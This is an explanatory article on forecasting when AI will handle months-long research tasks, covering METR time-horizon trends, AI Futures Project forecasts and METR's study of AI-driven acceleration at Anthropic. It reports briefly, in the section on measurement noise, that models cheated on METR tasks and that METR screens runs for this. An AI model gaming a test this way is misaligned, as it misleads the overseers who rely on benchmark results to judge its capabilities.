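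One method used by Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland puts a required time horizon into the usual date formula. It starts from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025, and uses a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic's median estimate of the required horizon was 1.5 months of work, while Lifland's was ten years.

Lifland's ten-year requirement applies to METR's tasks. For real work at a company, with the best engineers as the human comparison, he put the requirement at six months. The METR figure is 20 times as long, presumably because METR's tasks have clearer instructions and METR timed people who were new to each project.

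The dates below follow from the median inputs alone.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

Jurkovic gave the accelerating version a 40% chance and Lifland gave it 45%. They added about four months for making the coder fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one because companies have better models than they have released, and accounted for AI speeding up research in the meantime. Both had a median of 2027. In May 2025, after feedback on the model, Lifland moved his median to 2029.

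His 80% range for the requirement ran from one month to 1,200 years. The two ends are nearly 14 doublings apart, which shifts the date by more than five years if every doubling takes 4.5 months.

Their other method treats task length as one obstacle among several. It starts from the date when AI saturates RE-Bench, the collection of eight-hour machine-learning tasks. They estimated that date as 2026 by fitting a curve. The method then adds the months AI would need, at the 2024 rate of progress, to acquire each missing ability. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch supplied a third set of estimates.

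| Missing ability | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks at 80% success | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
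| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Task length is the largest item for Lifland and Jurkovic, at 42% and 49% of their totals. The totals are rough because medians don't strictly add up. For FutureSearch, task length is only 17%, because its forecasters expected more trouble from vague instructions, large codebases and unknown obstacles. When METR reports a longer horizon, someone who agrees with FutureSearch should change their forecast much less than someone who agrees with Lifland or Jurkovic.

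### Cutting the requirement from three years to one

The AI Futures Project later replaced the superhuman coder with a milestone that is easier to state, the automated coder. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) define it in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* as the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The programmers could still be useful at that point, since the definition only compares losing all of them with losing all the AI.

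The project's AI Futures Model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. Effective compute combines the computing power that goes into a model with improvements in the algorithms. The longer the required horizon, the more effective compute is needed and the later the forecast date.

In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the required 80% time horizon from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

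Tripling the required time horizon adds about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or about six months if the horizon doubles every four months. The table applies this calculation starting from Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in March 2026, assuming every doubling takes the same time.

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (1,000 hours) | December 2028 | January 2030 |
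| 1 year (2,000 hours) | April 2029 | June 2030 |
| 3 years (6,000 hours) | November 2029 | March 2031 |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | June 2030 | January 2032 |

On this calculation, Kokotajlo's new doubling time moved the date by 14 to 16 months, more than twice as much as the new requirement did. His mid-2028 median is earlier than the April 2029 date in the table because his forecast also allows for accelerating progress.

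A one-year requirement is less demanding than it sounds if it refers to METR's tasks. Naam's ratio between METR's trend and real work at OpenAI is 33, so a year on METR's scale corresponds to about 60 hours of real work, which seems too short to make a company's engineers dispensable. Allowing for testers who were new to the project lowers the ratio to between two and seven, which makes the requirement about 290 to 1,000 hours of real work.

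Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon also grew far more slowly than predicted in the original *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland's 20-fold conversion would have accounted for most of the 33-fold difference in level, leaving a factor of 1.65, which is less than one doubling, but it would not have accounted for the slower growth.

### Is any finite horizon enough?

By August the project's forecasters were unsure which horizon corresponds to the automated coder, or whether any finite one does (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They also write that people disagree strongly about how fast the doublings will accelerate, and that this disagreement can produce vastly different dates.

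The Redwood Research post forecasts horizons of years to decades on easily checked software tasks, but it puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, up from about 15%. On that forecast, even a horizon of decades on the easiest kind of work isn't enough to fully automate AI research.

In the August update, the forecasters prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they track uplift minus 1 and estimate how long it takes to double. Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes engineers three times as fast today and an automated coder would make them 33 times as fast. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 2 to 32, which is four doublings, or 20 months if each takes five months.

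This method still needs a threshold, and tripling the extra part at the threshold adds the same 1.6 doublings as before. But a company can observe uplift in its actual work without deciding how a benchmark task compares with a real project.

However, uplift is hard to measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a trial in which some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to do it without AI. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than the speed-up in the raw data. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time they spend on one task no longer measures how much they get done.

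Counting code has different problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Other researchers at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and only Claude had checked the mathematics.

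### METR's study of Anthropic

AI may speed up AI research long before it can do thousand-hour tasks alone. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

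METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Xinzhiyuan's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) gives the rates as about 15 points a year before and about 29 after. According to METR, faster growth in training compute did not explain this acceleration.

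People still directed the work, and the Indian Express reports that much of the acceleration came from researchers using AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In October, the longest time horizon reported for any model on METR's tasks was about one work week. Anthropic's unreleased models may have had longer horizons, but the speed-up seems unlikely to have depended on AI completing thousand-hour projects without human help.

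Suppose AI makes half of a research team's work ten times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. A 100-hour project now takes 50 + 5 = 55 hours, so the team works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would still take 50 hours, so the team could never work more than twice as fast. For a larger speedup, AI has to take over more of the remaining work, which probably includes the longest tasks and those that depend most on judgment. A required horizon is therefore more useful for forecasting when AI can replace researchers than when research speeds up.

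How much of the acceleration came from AI is uncertain. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff estimates were much higher. In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave the polls little weight, partly because, as Infobae notes, making individual employees faster does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

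The estimate of 1.9 also depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

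METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration because the index focuses on easily checked tasks and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may have underestimated the acceleration if the index misses growth in real-world effects, or if automating more research tasks speeds up progress again. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

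Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the details behind the claim about computing power. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have given other developers a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

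The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result at least went against its expectations. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

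### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR published its study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. This is consistent with METR's figures, since 80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7. They put this five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even with the most aggressive settings, Kokotajlo's, their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November 2026.

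They focus on the superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone than the automated coder. A company reaches it roughly when it would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time* by Mowshowitz.

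| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |

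Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running. Apart from the full AI Futures Model, these methods extrapolate something other than task length, so they don't require an assumption about how long a task AI must be able to complete. METR's trend alone would give a later date. If Astra's 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours, and the 80% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would not reach one year of work until early 2029.

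The November dates agree partly because several methods use the same evidence from Anthropic. These dates are also subject to METR's uncertainty. If progress had accelerated only 1.3-fold and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.24, which is much less surprising. With a threefold acceleration and the same 80% share, the factor would be 2.6.

The February 2027 date needs particular caution. It comes from the small fraction of simulations in which something happened to which the model had assigned a very low probability. If the model failed to predict the past three months because its structure is wrong, selecting the simulations that match those months would not correct its predictions for the next three. The forecasters say they could not reach strong conclusions about why the model was wrong. They also published quickly and warn of possible modelling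 errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusions.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless companies slowed down.

### Milestones that still use task length

OpenAI describes its goals partly in terms of task length. In September 2026 the company said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the level of an automated research intern. Such an intern works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The direction must matter a good deal, because in OpenAI's October data, agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own.

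OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes, as quoted in the Indian Express, as a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment". That description doesn't specify a task length in hours. If a 40-hour 50% horizon in September 2026 doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 1,280 hours, or nearly eight months of work, in March 2028. METR's trend would therefore reach thousand-hour software tasks close to OpenAI's target date.

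Another September 2026 forecast gives a similar date. In a paper with more than 20 authors, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. On METR's trend, the 50% horizon would by then be about 2,300 hours, and the 80% horizon would be 380 to 570 hours, or roughly two to three and a half months of work. The paper's date therefore roughly matches METR's trend if automating a project means succeeding 80% of the time.

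Neither date conflicts with METR's findings at Anthropic. Before AI does whole months of research, there would be a period in which it speeds up people who still choose the projects and check the results. If that speed-up keeps growing, it could also bring the later milestones forward. An extrapolation that assumes a constant doubling time leaves this out.

### METR's simpler model

Forecasts can also avoid requiring a single task length by modeling automation as a gradual increase. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa described such a model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It simplifies the AI Futures Model and uses deliberately conservative assumptions.

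The model treats the automated share of AI research as an S-shaped function of the logarithm of computing power, according to an automated source check for Longterm Wiki's *AI Timelines*. On such a curve, AI might do a fifth of the work, then half, then nearly all of it, and each increase speeds up the research that leads to the next. The same check mentions a 14-year time horizon as equivalent to 95% automation, so Kwa may still have used task length to help set or test the curve.

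Kwa's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research was late 2032, assuming progress continued at the rates when he wrote. In most of his simulations, research output was 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. He concluded that existing trends would probably produce extremely powerful AI even without the full automation of coding and the superhuman research taste that the AI Futures Model relies on. His date is about five years later than the AI Futures Project's new one, but he calculated it nine months before METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled.

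## How uncertain are these forecasts, and where does the uncertainty come from?

A forecast that AI will reach a thousand-hour time horizon in January 2028 could easily be wrong by a year. Some of the uncertainty is in the measurements, and some is in what forecasters mean by a thousand-hour task. Because the date depends on counting doublings, one can convert any error in the horizon or the target into months:

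shift in date = doubling time × log₂(size of the error)

If the horizon doubles every four months, a twofold error moves the date by four months and a tenfold error by about 13. The table starts from the 16-hour horizon that METR estimated for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026.

| Source of uncertainty | Range or change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 3 to 7 months | 24 months |
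| Field | Horizon ten times shorter on judgment tasks | 13 months later |
| Starting value | 8.5 to 55 hours | 11 months |
| Reliability | 80% success instead of 50% | 9 months later |
| Target | 2,000 hours instead of 1,000 | 4 months later |

Doubling time adds the most uncertainty because the forecast multiplies it by six, the number of doublings between 16 hours and 1,000 hours. Its range runs from METR's fastest published trend to its slowest and has no probability attached, while the range for the starting value is METR's 95% confidence interval. The target and the reliability are choices, so a forecaster can remove the uncertainty they add by stating them.

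The tenfold figure for judgment tasks is a rough guess. With Naam's factor of 33 for real research at OpenAI, the delay would be 20 months. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work: a computer scores every task, no other agents take part, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many workers. His objection is weaker for theorem proving, where a computer can also check the result, but a six-month project at a company usually differs from METR's tasks in all of these ways.

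Nine months may also be too small an allowance for reliability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. By Hilton's formula, a 99% horizon would be 1/99 as long as a 50% horizon, which would add more than two years to the forecast. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Such high reliability matters less for proving a theorem, because Lean can pick out the successful attempts.

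Even the 80% horizon depends on whether it refers to a task of typical difficulty for its length or to a randomly chosen one, which may be unusually hard. Zhao notes that in Moss's analysis, differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length change the 80% horizon by a factor of about ten.

### Why the starting value is so noisy

The best models of 2025 had horizons of roughly one to four hours, but METR's original collection had only 14 tasks in that range, according to Shashwat Goel's *How to game the METR plot* (2025). Just six took between two and four hours, and most of those came from cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks and none of the six longer ones, so the fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes. Goel suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model in cybersecurity for safety reasons. If so, avoiding that one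 subject noticeably lowered the model's horizon.

The task descriptions are public, so a company could also raise its model's measured horizon by training on similar tasks. This could happen unintentionally, because AI companies have commercial reasons to train models in machine learning and cybersecurity. The measured horizon may then overstate what the model can do on other kinds of tasks.

Goel also suspected that METR's choice of a logistic curve produced the steady trend. A METR employee replied that a very different curve still gave exponential growth. Another commenter estimated each horizon using only tasks of similar length, and got wider intervals but much the same trend. Goel accepted that the choice of curve probably didn't matter. His critique is therefore a good reason to distrust a single model's horizon, but a weaker reason to distrust the long-run growth rate.

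Small differences in score can become large differences in time horizon, as a further comment shows. OpenAI's o3 scored 66% on METR's tasks, GPT-5 scored 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%, yet Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's horizon and three times o3's. The five-point gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 equals eight or nine of the original 170 tasks, if every task has equal weight. If horizons double every four months, that gap moves the forecast by four months.

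The noise grew as models approached the limit of the tasks.

| Model | METR's estimate | 95% interval | Width at a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | | About a factor of two each way | 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 15 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 11 months |

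The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower than the two before it, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the upper end is not very trustworthy. Before METR corrected its estimate for Opus 4.6, Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. The difference between eight and 20 hours would shift a forecast by five months.

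Adding longer tasks would help, but METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take the work, since they might have to leave their jobs. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate instead of measured times for 29% of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 collection.

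Other choices matter less. Using the arithmetic mean of people's times instead of the geometric mean would make the times about 25% longer, which would shift the forecasts by just over a month. METR's March correction of up to 20% also shifts them by just over a month.

The treatment of cheating can change an estimate much more. METR's 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. The lowest figure presumably comes from counting cheated runs as failures, the middle one from leaving them out, and the highest from counting them as successes. METR says it searches for suspicious runs with language models and keywords, and several people then review those runs and decide how to score them.

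The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or 18 months. Cheating would rank second in the budget if it had its own row. Testing on more tasks wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because when a model cheats, we can't tell whether it could have done the task honestly. Formal proofs largely avoid the problem, as long as people check the theorem's statement and the model can't exploit a bug in Lean's kernel.

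### What the November tasks changed

METR's November 2026 collection includes much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America. Even the best models may fail them, which should make it easier to set an upper limit on a model's horizon. But the times humans need for these tasks are estimates. If the tasks take half as long as METR assumes, horizons near the top of the range could be about double their true values. Kinniment and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their report.

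The figures Faisal cites, a work week and a doubling time of 3.6 months, come without an uncertainty interval, so a forecaster has to assume one. The updated budget uses METR's historical factor of two in each direction, which gives a range of 20 to 80 hours for the work week. Naam cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models, made by Benjamin Todd of the organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd calculated it from Anthropic's capability index, but the conversion from index points to hours relies on METR's earlier results, so the estimate is not an independent check.

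A range of 3 to 5 months for the doubling time now seems reasonable, since the horizon is clearly growing faster than when it doubled every seven months. In OpenAI's internal data, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months.

| Source of uncertainty | November range or change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Horizon ten times shorter on judgment tasks | 12 months later |
| Doubling time | 3 to 5 months | 9 months |
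| Reliability | 80% success instead of 50% | 8 months later |
| Starting value | 20 to 80 hours | 7 months |
| Target | 2,000 hours instead of 1,000 | 4 months later |

The effect of the doubling time fell from 24 months to nine. About five months of that reduction come from the horizon's growth, which leaves 4.6 doublings to go instead of six, and the rest comes from excluding the slower rates. The improvement in the starting value is less certain. If the new interval were as wide as the one for Mythos Preview, the starting value's effect would be ten months instead of seven.

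### Combining the errors

These effects don't simply add up, because some of the errors are correlated. The most important correlation is between the starting value and the doubling time. In April 2025, o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. If Astra's true horizon in September 2026 was 40 hours, the horizon doubled every 3.7 months. If it was 20 hours, each doubling took 4.8 months, and if it was 80 hours, each took three months. A low starting value therefore usually comes with slower growth, and both make the forecast date later. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised a similar concern about 2025. Most of the longer tasks lack measured human times, so a consistent error in estimating them would also distort the apparent acceleration.

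The reliability required also depends on the field. When nobody can check a piece of work quickly, its users need it to be right more often, so forecasts about judgment tasks usually need a higher success threshold.

A small simulation can combine the errors by going through every combination of a few inputs:

- The horizon in September 2026 and the doubling time are 20 hours and 5 months (25% probability), 40 hours and 3.6 months (50%), or 80 hours and 3 months (25%).
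- A task with an estimated length of 1,000 hours really takes 500 hours (25%), 1,000 hours (50%) or 2,000 hours (25%).

This gives nine combinations. For example, going from 20 hours to 1,000 takes 5.6 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 28 months, so the horizon reaches 1,000 hours in January 2029. This combination has a probability of 25% × 50%, or 12.5%. The table repeats the calculation for four versions of the question, assuming that an 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon.

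| Version of the question | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, 50% success | July 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Software tasks, 80% success | February 2028 | October 2028 | December 2029 |
| Judgment tasks, 50% success | May 2028 | January 2029 | May 2030 |
| Judgment tasks, 80% success | December 2028 | October 2029 | May 2031 |

Changing the question moves the median by 21 months, which is more than the 17 or 18 months between the 10th and 90th percentiles in the top row, so two forecasters who agree about all the data could publish dates almost two years apart. The correlation between the starting value and the doubling time also moves the 90th percentile for software tasks at 50% success from August 2028 to January 2029.

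The probabilities are judgments, and three values per input can't represent extreme cases well. The simulation also assumes that each doubling takes as long as the one before. Faster doublings would change this forecast less than forecasts of longer horizons. METR notes that the rate at which doublings speed up can move the AI Futures Project's date for its automated coder from 2028 to 2050. For a thousand-hour horizon, making each doubling 10% shorter would bring the date forward by less than three months. Real errors can be larger than a simulation suggests. In 2026, for example, Ajeya Cotra had to revisit her prediction for the year ten months early.

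### Pauses, compute limits and faster research

If all the leading companies paused training, these capabilities would arrive later by up to the length of the pause. The delay would be shorter if the companies kept improving their algorithms or the software around their models. If only one company paused, the date would change only if that company would otherwise have got there first. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Forecasters can't use METR's data to judge whether that support will lead to a pause.

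Slower releases could have a similar effect on the chart even if progress continued inside the companies. METR's trend uses the release dates of public models, so a company might have a system that can do thousand-hour tasks for months before it appeared in the data.

Limits on computing power could slow the trend more gradually. Marcus expects that shortages of energy or chips, or the limits of training models for software tasks, may end the exponential growth. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that growth has recently been about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. If growth slowed to threefold a year in September 2026, with the horizon at 40 hours, the horizon would reach 1,000 hours in August 2029, 19 months later than the median. If the slowdown came a year later, with the horizon already at 400 hours, the delay would be only about five months.

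AI could also speed up its own development. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Anthropic's version of the index was rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025, which implies a doubling every four months. At the later rate of about 29 points a year, the horizon would double about every two months. If the 50% horizon grew equally fast, it would reach 1,000 hours in June 2027.

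That date depends on how much progress really accelerated. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better successors) cites METR's low and high figures of 1.3 and 3 times. By the same rule of thumb, these would give November 2027 and March 2027, respectively.

The forecasts also depend on what is causing the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, although METR rules out faster growth in training compute. If they are right, a limit on spending would also limit the acceleration, whereas an acceleration caused mainly by AI could continue even if budgets stopped growing faster.

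Forecasters should also avoid counting the same speed-up twice. Companies were already using AI for research when METR measured the 3.6-month doubling time, so that figure includes some of the speed-up. Dividing it by 1.9 would be correct only if AI had not helped develop the models in METR's trend.

### What a usable forecast should state

Besides a date and a probability, a forecast of long research tasks should state six things.

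| Item | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Task class | Open problems in number theory with formal statements | Judgment tasks could take a year longer |
| Method of counting hours | One specialist's time, including failed approaches | Counting 20,000 hours instead of 200 adds two years |
| Reliability | At least half of 20 problems chosen in advance | One success among many attempts could come much earlier |
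| Autonomy | No human help after the problem is set | The Riemann proof would fail this condition |
| Budget | At most $100,000 per problem, including failed attempts | Companies can spend far more on a famous problem |
| Conditions | A public model, and no general pause longer than three months | A long pause could make an otherwise good forecast wrong |

The method of counting hours should specify who does the work and how well they know the project. The estimate should also come before the AI's attempt.

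Autonomy is hard to define for long projects. METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI system could do a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager or with no feedback at all. METR can't tell from its data, because its tasks don't include extended exchanges with a person. Forecasters should specify how often people may intervene and whether they may suggest ideas.

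The budget matters because AI agents often beat people on cheap, simple tasks but fall behind as budgets grow and the work gets harder, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. A forecast should therefore give a spending limit and include the cost of failures.

A complete forecast might give a 40% chance that, by the end of 2028, a public AI model will prove or disprove at least 10 of 20 open problems in number theory. Independent specialists would choose the problems in advance and estimate that each would take one expert about 1,000 hours, including failed approaches. The model would receive only the formal statements and have a budget of up to $100,000 per problem. Lean would check the proofs, and the forecast would be void if all the leading companies paused training for more than three months.
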